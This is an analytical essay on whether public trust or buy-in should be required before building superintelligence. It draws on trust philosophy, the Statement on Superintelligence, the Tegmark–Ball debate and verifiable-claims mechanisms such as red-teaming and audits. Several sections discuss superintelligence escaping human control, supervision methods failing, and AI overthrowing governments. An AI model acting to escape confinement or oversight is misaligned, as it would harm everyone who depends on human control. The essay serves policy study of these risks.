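# Public trust as a condition for building general AI, and how trust in AI developers is shown and measured

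## What trust in an AI developer means

Public trust in AI developers is ordinary people's willingness to depend on the companies that build the most capable AI, although they cannot fully check what those companies do. It has become a policy question because several of these companies say they intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence would greatly outperform all people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a ban on building it until, among other conditions, the public has accepted the project. Judging that demand requires knowing what it would mean for the public to trust a company with superintelligence, and how anyone could tell whether the company deserved that trust.

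Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known in the United States and Britain, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among their Chinese competitors. Some state their aims openly. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and says the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Since 2025, Meta has talked about building superintelligence.

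Outsiders can use a finished model and read what its developer publishes about it. The training data, most internal test results, and details of how the model is secured and how staff use it before release stay inside the company unless it chooses to disclose them or a law requires it to. Even if they were disclosed, most people would lack the specialist knowledge to understand the results. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a briefing on corporations in general, observes that many failures of trustworthiness have exploited unequal knowledge of this kind. It argues that transparency only puts material in the public domain, where people with less time or expertise often cannot find, follow or assess it.

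### Trust, reliance and their neighbours

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), an influential paper by the philosopher Annette Baier, describes trust as accepting vulnerability to another's possible ill will, or lack of good will, without expecting it. Baier treats trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with C, where C is something A cares about and B has some discretion in looking after it. B can be a firm or a nation as well as a person. This discretion is dangerous because a surgeon or plumber who has done bad work can pass it off as an honest exercise of judgement. The special risk in trusting is therefore harm that one has not noticed yet, or that somebody has disguised.

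This fits an AI developer closely. Other people leave it to decide how long to test a model, which warning signs to take seriously and when to stop, and they may not find out for a long time if it decides badly. It also matters what the developer is trusted with. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides on his own to paint the nursery purple. He means well, but he has taken charge of more than the parents entrusted to him. Similarly, a person may trust a company to help with a tax form without trusting it to build a system that could change how everyone lives. The survey question "do you trust this company?" does not, on its own, distinguish between the two.

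Reliance is broader than trust. In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Customers can likewise rely on a shopkeeper to keep food safe because he cares about his profits. Baier counts this as trust only if they also rely on his good will. An office worker who uses a chatbot every day because her employer insists on it relies on the developer but may not trust it at all.

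Philosophers dispute whether good will is the additional element that trust requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* reports the objections that people trust strangers without presuming any good will in them, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, replaced good will with self-interest. In his view, trustworthy people treat the other party's interests as part of their own because they want the relationship to continue. This seems a more realistic motive for a company than good will. The encyclopedia's counterexample is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He serves the interests that keep them in the job but ignores another without their knowing. An AI developer could be in a similar position. Wanting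 to keep its users gives it a reason to make a good product, but a much weaker reason to tell them about a danger they would otherwise never hear about.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to the person trusting it, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. This willingness to take a risk separates trust from confidence, predictability and cooperation. In a distinction the paper takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, someone who is confident does not consider the alternatives, as when a person leaves the house each morning without a weapon, while someone who trusts recognizes that the other party might disappoint them and goes ahead anyway. Predictability is not enough for trust, since nobody will risk bringing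 bad news to a boss who always punishes the bearer. People also cooperate without trust when a third party would punish a cheat, or when they have nowhere else to go.

Liking is a friendly feeling, which a chatbot's pleasant manner can produce whatever its maker's safeguards are like. Acceptance is a willingness to use a technology or let it go ahead, and may be mere resignation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, found that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than a hundred times per paper on average, though only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. AGI was almost absent from the empirical work. A published figure for "trust in AI" may therefore measure something else, and it probably concerns ordinary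 present-day uses, not the systems the Statement's signatories have in mind.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier writers had listed between one and ten traits that make a person seem trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reduced these to three. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable, so most people would not see integrity in a company that pursues profit at all costs, even if it behaved consistently.

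A good test of a frontier developer's ability is whether it can keep a model within the computers and permissions that its staff have set, even when the model can write and run software by itself. Ability is specific to a domain, so building an excellent coding assistant is weak evidence that a developer can do this. Confining a model takes different skills from making it capable, and a more capable model is presumably harder to confine.

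Benevolence is harder to apply to a company. Mayer and colleagues had in mind something like a mentor's attachment to a protégé, which a company can hardly feel for millions of strangers. But outsiders can ask whether a company's decisions take into account people who will never pay it. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model would please subscribers but also make it easier to defraud pensioners. Delaying the release would cost the developer money, and the pensioners, most of whom have never used the product, would never learn of the choice. What the developer does in this case is better evidence of benevolence than how it treats its customers, because it has a financial reason to treat customers well.

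A developer shows integrity when it keeps a promise to publish its safety test results even after a test goes badly. A long series of good published results is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that hid its failures could publish the same series.

The three qualities vary independently and by degree, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust. An honest and public-spirited developer that cannot secure its models is still dangerous. But in the model, trust depends on the *perceived* level of each quality and on the truster's general propensity to trust, so two people with the same information may reach different conclusions, and both may be wrong about the company. Mayer and colleagues built the model for one individual's trust in another at work. They expect integrity to matter most early on and benevolence to matter more as the parties get to know each other. A public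 that knows a company only through its product and the news may never reach that later stage. O'Neill and Bardrick's list suits institutions better in this respect because it leaves out good will and includes only honesty, competence, and reliability in both.

### Friends and services

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that it is a mistake to look for good will in a company. He separates interpersonal trust, which concerns someone's character and rests on morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests on laws and security technologies and allows strangers to deal with one another. Asking a friend to take a parcel across town relies on interpersonal trust, while paying the post office to deliver it relies on social trust, the only kind that can support a worldwide delivery service. In his view, people regularly confuse the two and treat companies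 as friends when they are services, and companies profit from the confusion. He expects AI that converses in ordinary language to make this confusion worse.

Schneier's social trust consists of reliability and predictability. Baier would call much of that reliance, and Mayer and colleagues say that predictability falls short of trust. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it also matters in practice. If good will is too much to expect of a company, the public needs something like the safety rules that let airline passengers board without knowing the airline's motives. Schneier holds that the market will not provide this and that governments must. With enough such rules, people would have less need to trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beyond a certain threshold, the more one monitors and constrains someone, the less one trusts them. But rules and inspections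 work best on machines that engineers already understand. For a system that nobody has built before, much would still depend on the developer's judgement, and there trust in Baier's sense is hard to avoid.

### Trusted or not, trustworthy or not

Trust is an attitude people hold toward a developer, while trustworthiness is a property of the developer itself, so people may trust a developer that isn't trustworthy or not trust one that is.

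| | The developer is trustworthy | The developer is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Well-placed trust | Misplaced trust: people accept a danger they would refuse if they knew of it |
| **People do not trust it** | Misplaced mistrust: people refuse something safe and useful | Well-placed mistrust |

Onora O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives examples of both misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust. Supposedly canny professionals entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents in Britain and Germany mistrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and exposed their own and other people's children to measles. If voters and officials misplaced their trust in a careless AI developer, they would let it go ahead and relax the scrutiny that might have exposed its carelessness. Misplaced mistrust would hold back a careful developer,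 perhaps to the advantage of a rival with worse safeguards and a better reputation. If public trust were the only condition for building general AI, a trusted company would be allowed to build it even if it were careless, and a mistrusted one would be barred however careful it was.

O'Neill therefore does not treat a rise in trust as good in itself. In the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life" and that the aim is to place and refuse trust intelligently. Baier's moral test supports the same view. A trust relationship is bad to the extent that either side depends on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about the dependence. A developer whose good name rested on public ignorance of its failed safety tests would fail Baier's test. The people it deceived would not necessarily be foolish,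 since trust can rest on good evidence and still go to someone who does not deserve it.

A poll helps to locate a developer's row in the table, and an audit helps to locate its column. Pollsters ask people about their attitudes, which O'Neill points out need not rest on evidence. If 50,000 people buy a biscuit, they can all be wrong about it. Someone may also have little trust in bank managers in general but a good deal in her own, and the same could hold for "AI companies" and one particular developer. In *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill makes an exception for consumer rankings, which she says can help people place trust if a representative sample has rated a standardised product. Chatbot users might meet that condition for the quality of a chatbot's answers, but hardly any of them have seen how its developer contains a model or responds to a bad test result.

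Trustworthiness is harder to study than trust because the untrustworthy have to hide that they are untrustworthy. Auditors look for indirect evidence by checking a developer's performance against its claims and obligations. This does not necessarily increase trust. O'Neill remarked in 2009 that two or three decades of stricter accountability had coincided with falling trust in the polls, though by the 2017 briefing she thought the polls had changed little in recent years. She attributes this partly to accountability reports that are often unintelligible to the people meant to rely on them. She concludes that the empirical study of trust is largely a distraction. That seems right for someone deciding whom to depend on, but it is too strong when the question is whether the public has agreed to a project, because the answer then depends partly on people's attitudes, which an audit of the company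 cannot measure.

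## The case for making public trust a condition, and the objections

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known attempt to make public agreement a condition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and when the project has "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must be met, so scientific consensus would not be enough to lift the ban without public support.

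Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. By July 2026 the total had reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. O'Brien's *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025) lists among the first to sign the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, wrote to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. In March 2023 his group had asked the industry to pause developing more powerful models, and no major company did.

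The signatories had different reasons for signing, some of which Tegmark described in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira in November 2025. Mullen saw loss of control over AI as a national security threat. Others, "from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders", feared that superintelligence would leave workers dependent on handouts, and religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. Proof that a superintelligence was controllable might satisfy Mullen, but it would do little for someone worried about workers' dependence on handouts, who would have to rely on the public condition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell seems to have had only the scientific condition in mind. He calls the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" in the Institute's account of the launch, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call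 for a Prohibition* (2026).

The thirty words leave open which public must agree, how large a majority is needed, who would ask and whether people could later change their minds. The scope of the ban is also unclear, because the Statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas the press release uses "most". A system that beat everyone at science, law and programming but was poor at judging people might meet the second definition but not the first. The signatories also don't specify who would build it. Somebody could accept a superintelligence from an international laboratory but refuse one from a private company, so buy-in to the project differs from trust in a developer. In practice the two are hard to separate, because few people will accept a project if they distrust everyone able to carry it out.

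Tegmark told Shapira that the vagueness was deliberate. He said campaigners against child pornography had built a consensus that there should be a law before experts worked out details such as the age at which childhood ends. His opponent, Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, had opened by objecting that a ban has to define what it bans. Ball expected any legal definition to cover useful systems that threatened nobody, such as an AI that had largely solved mathematics and reasoned better than any lawyer. Tegmark replied that the law should list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and not mention superintelligence. Developers would have to show independent experts that their systems would not cause these harms.

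A list of harms might work for the scientific condition, but it is less useful for public buy-in because people need some description of what they are agreeing to. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of general AI contains a judgement about what is worth building. OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work and so ranks other work lower. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that includes physical skill, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar home. The paper also argues that when only large companies promote a vision of general AI, the values that prevail reflect power without legitimacy. Whoever words the question for the public would therefore settle part of the answer by choosing a definition.

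### Broader and weaker demands

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), the Institute's executive director, had already made a broader demand that governments "close the gates" to general AI as well as superintelligence by capping the computing power developers may use to train and run models. He writes that humanity may eventually choose to build such systems, but that the decision should be made "deliberately by humanity as a whole" and only once the science and institutions exist to do it safely.

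A social licence is much weaker. It is informal, revocable acceptance of an industry by the people it affects, beyond what the law requires. The term comes from mining, where villagers may block the road to a mine even if the company holds every permit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied a similar idea to AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He warned that the industry would lose its "social permission" to consume scarce energy unless AI brought benefits in fields such as health and education. A company could meet Nadella's condition by selling useful products, without ever asking anyone about superintelligence.

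Some developers have promised the public a larger role. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* says that the governance of the most powerful systems, and decisions about deploying them, "must have strong public oversight". That still falls well short of the Statement, whose signatories want the public to decide before anyone builds such a system. Overseers may be able to watch and criticise without being able to refuse permission. And if the public has its say only at deployment, it must rely on the developer to keep the finished system confined until then.

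### The consent argument

The moral argument for the public condition has three premises:

1. Building superintelligence would put everyone at serious risk.
2. Nobody may impose a serious risk on other people without their consent or the approval of an authority they accept.
3. Neither that consent nor that approval exists now.

If all three are true, nobody may build superintelligence yet, however good their intentions.

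Ball rejects the claim of serious risk. In Shapira's debate, he put the chance that AI would take control of the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. He said nobody had given a persuasive account of how extinction would happen, and he doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to one of Ball's essays, attributes to him the view that superintelligence would not be that powerful. It argues that an AI would not need to be omnipotent to be lethal, only better than us.

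Tegmark's own estimate was that humanity would lose control in over 90% of cases if governments did nothing. He cited a calculation by his group at MIT in which a popular method for supervising superintelligence failed 92% of the time, even in the most optimistic scenario. That is a result about one method under one set of modelling assumptions, and it cannot support a forecast for the whole world. He was more persuasive about the companies' good sense. The makers of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it had they known what it did. (Tegmark put the toll at over 100,000 American babies. It was nearer 10,000 worldwide, with few in the United States, because the American regulator had declined to approve the drug. The true history suits his argument better.)

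The premise does not require a probability near 90%. If the outcome is extinction, even Ball's 0.01% chance means 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The case should not rely too heavily on this calculation, since one can attach a tiny probability of disaster to almost any invention. Estimates from people who work on AI are better support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that surpasses people at every task. It also quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. These estimates are opinions, not measurements, but if a factory's managers said the same about their own plant, its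 neighbours would reasonably call the risk serious.

The premise about consent looks too strong at first, because if it required each exposed person to agree, it would forbid nearly everything. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them, and nobody held a vote on the car. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the Statement's conditions. Most have not, though a few have faced similar conditions. In 1978, Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a completed nuclear power station.

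But it also allows approval by an authority that people accept, and drivers have that approval. Legislatures decide who may drive, how fast and with what insurance, and voters can replace the legislators. Cars did come before the rules. In Shapira's debate, Ball defended that order as the normal American way, in which companies build something, courts make them pay for the harm it does, and governments turn the lessons into standards. But he conceded that lawsuits handle extreme risks badly, because the damages from a pandemic, for example, could exceed everything a company owns. "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Tegmark asked. He argued that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars but fails for hydrogen bombs, because even one mistake would be unacceptable.

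Tegmark's favourite comparison, drug approval, gives limited support for requiring public buy-in. Independent experts weigh a medicine's benefits against its harms without asking whether the public wants it. The public's role was to elect the legislators who created the agency. If this is enough for drugs, an AI regulator with a clear legal mandate might be enough for superintelligence, and the consent argument would then support a licensing law without requiring a separate test of public opinion. Ball remarked at the end of the debate that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself, which was true at least of its call for public buy-in.

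The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a fuller account of what makes an authority acceptable. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. He argues that when the stakes are high, such power must meet three conditions to be justified. It must serve a good purpose. Its holders must follow public rules and stay within limits, and others must be able to challenge and replace them. The holders must also have the right to exercise it, which for Lazar comes from democratic authorisation. He rejects the view that people acquire a right to govern by being good at it.

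Lazar was writing about systems already in use, such as those that allocate welfare payments or moderate online speech, whereas a company that trains a model is not yet governing anyone. Applying his account to superintelligence requires the further claim that building such a system amounts to acquiring power over people, because whoever controlled it could shape everyone's options to a degree that no platform can. On this reading, the consent argument does not depend entirely on the risk of extinction, since even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give its owners power over people who had never agreed to it. Lazar allows that a sufficiently good end could justify power without authorisation, but only where less objectionable means would not achieve something comparable. Aguirre and Tegmark can reply that such means exist, because both maintain that controllable, specialised AI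 can deliver most of the benefits. If they are wrong and only superintelligence could cure certain diseases, the case for going ahead without permission would be stronger.

The premise that no approval exists now can reasonably be disputed, because developers in a democracy may do what the law does not forbid, and voters have elected governments that chose not to forbid building general AI. Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", in that people have an impulse and the government responds. Public silence would then mean that the public had no objection so far. Lazar offers a reply by comparing authorisation to consent. Consent is doubtful when the person giving it does not know what it is for, and others must be able to tell that it has been given and not withdrawn. In his example, a town secretly picks 100 residents by computer to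 fine people for littering and keeps no record. A stranger who claims to be one of them has no authority over you, since you cannot check. A legislature that has never discussed superintelligence has authorised it even less clearly than the town authorised those residents. Ball confirmed to Shapira that the Action Plan he helped to write mentions neither superintelligence nor AGI, partly because its writers could not be sure they meant the same thing by the words.

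People who approve a power station can later elect a government that closes it, but nobody could take back their approval of superintelligence if it escaped human control or made its owners too strong to remove. That seems to me the best reason to demand more explicit agreement for superintelligence than for ordinary technologies, and to demand it in advance.

### What if the public is wrong, or rivals go ahead?

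A public that knows little about AI could approve a dangerous project or refuse a safe one. Lazar's comparison with consent addresses mistaken approval, which would carry little authority. Mistaken refusal is harder to deal with. Doctors must respect a patient's refusal of an operation, even if the reason is foolish, but a majority that refuses a technology also decides for the minority who wanted the cure. As an example, Ball told Shapira that if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether a future model was likely to take over the world, he thought it would vote no, nine to none. A panel of union representatives and other interested parties, asked whether the same model might eliminate jobs, could well block it. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and said he would be happy to begin with a single light requirement, a quantitative case that a model would not overthrow the US government. This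 would keep the safety condition but give up much of the public buy-in.

Ball also pointed out that America's founders distrusted raw democratic impulse and put deliberative bodies between the people and the law. That is a reason not to govern by opinion poll, but it is consistent with asking Congress, which is one of those bodies.

The argument from foreign competition is that, even if the three premises are true, a country that acted on them would leave its citizens exposed to the same risk from a foreign laboratory, over which they would have even less say. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who support a halt, accept much of this. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years. They propose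 a coalition, led by the two countries, that would bring in or restrain everyone else. Members would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a level that some existing models exceed, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

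Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Tegmark is more hopeful about China because he thinks the Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. Part of his evidence is Elon Musk's account of how glum Chinese officials looked after Musk warned them. So the argument from competition defeats a rule that binds only one company or country, but it is weaker against a verified agreement, though nobody knows whether governments would sign one.

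Ball fears that the agreement itself could lead to a tyranny in which a small group controls the decisive tool. He told Shapira that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, and under a ban only a specially approved group, perhaps a global cartel of governments, could do so. According to thezvi, Ball said that he would have kept quiet about a statement that we should never build superintelligence, because his worry was the promise to lift the ban once someone had shown it to be safe. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove superintelligence safe and thinks that the most one can ask for is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scher and colleagues grant that their agreement would create some authoritarian risk, but they consider it smaller than the risk on the present course. Lazar's requirements would also apply to an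 approved laboratory, which would need public rules, outside scrutiny and people with the power to dismiss its managers, none of which a ban creates by itself.

Another objection is that trustworthiness would be a better condition than trust, since the public can trust the wrong company. Trustworthiness is the better defence against disaster, but it does not settle who has the right to decide. If a surgeon with a perfect record operates on a sleeping stranger who never agreed to it, the surgeon's skill makes the operation safer but not permissible. A developer with an excellent record would be in a similar position, so the consent argument needs both conditions. The Statement comes close to having both. Its scientific condition concerns whether superintelligence "will be done safely" rather than whether the developer is trustworthy, but scientists could hardly predict safety without judging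 the developer's honesty and competence.

### The practical argument

Executives usually give a different reason to seek public trust, which is that they will fail without it:

1. To build general AI, a developer needs permits, electricity, customers and favourable laws.
2. Other people can withhold all of these, and will do so if they distrust the industry enough.
3. So a developer that wants to finish the job must first win the public's trust.

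Nadella's warning about energy is an argument of this type. Thezvi reports another version, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls hearing inside the company. People there said they needed to "sell the public on AGI", or an angry public would not let them build it.

The list of needs is realistic for today's developers, whose data centres require land, power and water. But a developer can build where officials are more welcoming and sell mainly to companies and governments. As AI takes over more of the developer's own work, it may also depend less on outside customers or staff. The argument is therefore weakest in the case that matters most, because a company close to superintelligence would have the least to fear from public anger.

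The history of nuclear power and genetically modified food offers some evidence on whether distrust leads people to withhold anything. One reason to doubt that it does is that people often use products they do not trust, such as a chatbot their employer requires. The companies that ignored the 2023 letter also went on to build more powerful models. But the public can obstruct a company without boycotting its product. A few hundred residents at a planning meeting may be enough to delay a data centre, even if most of them use ChatGPT. They may be objecting to their electricity bills, though, in which case the developer could satisfy them with cheaper power without finding out what they think about superintelligence.

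Even if both factual claims are true, the conclusion is weaker than a moral condition. It gives a developer a reason to seek trust, which publicity may win more easily than good conduct. The phrase Kokotajlo remembers is about selling. Defenders of the practical argument can reply that manufactured trust does not last, because an accident or a whistleblower will expose it and the backlash will do the developer more harm than honesty would have. This is a good answer for a bank or an airline, which must keep its customers for decades, but a developer racing to build superintelligence may need public goodwill for only a few years. If the truth came out after the system was finished, the developer would already have what it wanted, and the public would have lost much of its power to respond.

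Trust won by publicity would not satisfy the consent argument. People who approved because a company had hidden its failed tests would not have agreed to what they got. Their approval would still be enough for the practical argument, as long as it lasted.

### Four readings of "strong public buy-in"

Suppose the ban is in force in the United States, scientists have reached a broad consensus that one design is safe, and a developer applies to build it. Only public buy-in is missing. The Statement is compatible with at least four ways of establishing buy-in. The thresholds below are illustrations, since the signatories give none.

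| Reading | Who would decide | What would count as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Poll majority | About 1,000 adults in a representative sample | At least 60% say yes |
| Act of a legislature | Members of Congress and the president | A law that lifts the ban for this design |
| Referendum | Everyone who turns out to vote | More than half of votes cast, with a minimum turnout |
| Citizens' assembly | About 100 residents, drawn by lot, who hear evidence for several weeks | Two-thirds recommend approval, and the government has promised to follow |

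A poll costs little and takes little time, so a developer could commission several and publish only the best. Suppose the threshold is 60% and true support is 58%. A random sample of 1,000 people would still show 60% or more about one time in ten. With ten such polls, the developer would have roughly a two-in-three chance of getting at least one that passed. A rule could prevent this by fixing the number of polls in advance and requiring that all of them be published, but someone would still have to write the question and interpret the answers. Campaigners can interpret results as loosely as companies can. In one poll, 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. Hardin's press release quotes Tegmark as saying, on that basis, that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the 95% would include anyone who had no opinion. Respondents also bear no responsibility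 for the result, and many may have thought about the question for only a few seconds.

An act of Congress comes nearest to Lazar's idea of authorisation. Legislators can summon witnesses and attach limits to their approval, and voters know whom to blame. The vote could still misrepresent the public, because the developer might lobby for a clause deep inside a spending bill, or an industry that expected to lose business might lobby against a harmless system. Ball calls the second danger likely in any regulatory regime, because established interests would use the rules to keep out competition. He also observes that the American system makes new laws hard to pass. At present this protects developers, since Congress would have to pass a law to stop them. Once a ban was in force, the same difficulty would protect the ban, and a project with wide support might wait years for a vote.

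A referendum has the clearest claim to show what the public wants, because voters decide for themselves. The United States has no procedure for a national one, so Congress and the states would have to create it or settle for votes in individual states. Voters would face a yes-or-no question about a design that few of them understood, and the developer could outspend its critics. Many would probably ask a chatbot for advice, quite possibly one made by the applicant. Lazar cites research in which language models with a built-in opinion shifted the views of people writing with them. A result of 51 to 49 would satisfy the rule in the table, but it is hard to call that *strong* buy-in when nearly half of the voters had refused a risk they would still have to bear. Unlike most decisions made by referendum, this one might not be reversible by a later vote.

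This reading best answers the worry about a misinformed public, because the members of a citizens' assembly would know far more than the average voter by the time they decided. But the other 99.99% of the population would not have taken part, and might see no reason to accept the verdict of a hundred strangers, particularly if the organisers had chosen the expert witnesses or the developer had paid for the event. Members may also come to disagree with everyone else because of what they have learned. Their recommendation would then be good evidence of what the public would accept after weeks of study, but not of what it accepts now. A government could reduce the problem by sending the recommendation to Congress or to a referendum, but that would bring back the problems of those methods.

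If the condition is meant to satisfy the consent argument, I think the most defensible minimum is an explicit act of a legislature, preferably passed after an assembly has examined the evidence in public. Polls are better used as a warning. If Congress approved the project while repeated surveys showed that most people opposed it, the law would be valid but would lack strong public buy-in.

All four procedures would consult only Americans, although the first premise is that superintelligence endangers everyone. Brazilians and Nigerians, for example, would share the risk but have no representative in Congress and no place in the assembly. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would only partly include them, because the Executive Council at its head would begin with two members, the United States and China.

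## What a developer can claim and let others check

Congress, a citizens' assembly or any other body deciding whether to approve a superintelligence project would need to know how careful the developer was, but the developer would hold most of the evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) sets out ways for companies to make such evidence available. Its 59 authors worked at AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, and at universities and research institutes. More than 80 AI organisations had already published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed its own. Brundage and colleagues wanted trust in AI to work more like trust in air travel, where passengers rely on safety rules and institutions rather than a manufacturer's publicity.

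### Verifiable claims

A verifiable claim is a statement that could be false and that someone can produce evidence for or against. The evidence only has to make the claim more or less likely, which is a lower standard than mathematical proof. Brundage and colleagues list several claims a developer might make. One is that it will follow its published rules for using data, which a single record of a forbidden use would refute. This is easier to check than the claim that it will broadly act in line with society's interests, since it is hard to think of any record that would show that claim to be false.

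Brundage and colleagues say a developer "earns" trust by providing evidence for its claims, and is "trustworthy" if it routinely provides enough. This is narrower than trustworthiness as competence, honesty and regard for other people's interests. A company could prove everything it said about its data centres while building something that nobody should build. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and say that trustworthiness also depends on a developer's values, whether it involves the people it affects, and what those people can do if it harms them. Verifiable claims are therefore good evidence of integrity and sometimes of ability, but weak evidence of benevolence.

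### Ten ways to back up a claim

Brundage and colleagues recommend ten mechanisms for producing evidence. The institutional ones change people's incentives or make their conduct visible, while the others rely on software or computing hardware. The claims in the table are examples.

| Type | Mechanism | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing: outsiders examine confidential records | "We ran every test that our policy requires before release" |
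| Institutional | Red-team exercises: specialists attack the system as an enemy would | "Ten security experts spent a month trying to make the model write working malware, and failed" |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties: outsiders receive payment for finding faults | "Nobody has yet won our reward for defeating this safeguard" |
| Institutional | Incident sharing: developers report failures and near misses | "We have corrected the fault behind last year's accident" |
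| Software | Audit trails: a log records each step in building and running a system | "Nobody changed the model between its last safety test and its release" |
| Software | Interpretability: researchers study how a model reaches its outputs | "The model ignores race when it assesses loan applications" |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | "Nobody can tell from the model whether we trained it on your medical record" |
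| Hardware | Secure hardware: chips isolate sensitive data and programs | "Thieves cannot copy the model from these chips" |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | "This project used a tenth of our computing power" |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | "University researchers got the same results when they repeated our experiment" |

The privacy techniques come closest to a mathematical guarantee. One of them, differential privacy, adds random noise to data so that analysts can see patterns in a group without learning about individuals. Brundage and colleagues explain it with a survey in which each person secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails flip again and answer according to the second flip. Suppose 40% of people say yes. About a quarter of the whole sample said yes by chance, so the other 15 points come from the half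 who told the truth, and the true figure is about 30%. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes was sincere. Users may expect more than this technique delivers, though. It hides whether a person's record is in the data, but somebody could still infer things about that person from the general pattern.

Measuring computing power is unusual because it can reveal what a developer has left out. If a company has far more computing power than its reported project needed, an auditor can ask what the rest was used for. Incident sharing is weaker in this respect. Regular reports show that a company finds and admits some of its failures, but Brundage and colleagues note that showing the reports are complete would take other mechanisms.

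Brundage and colleagues also concede that narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones that matter most to society. Researchers can check a model's score on one measure of safety far more easily than they can check that it is safe. Even when a claim can be checked, people may not check it, since consumers often choose convenience over the privacy they say they value. And even when somebody proves a claim false, the people harmed by the technology may lack the power to stop the company. Brundage and colleagues conclude that regulation is also necessary. All three problems would be acute for superintelligence, where the most important claim, that people can control the system, is about as broad as a safety claim can be.

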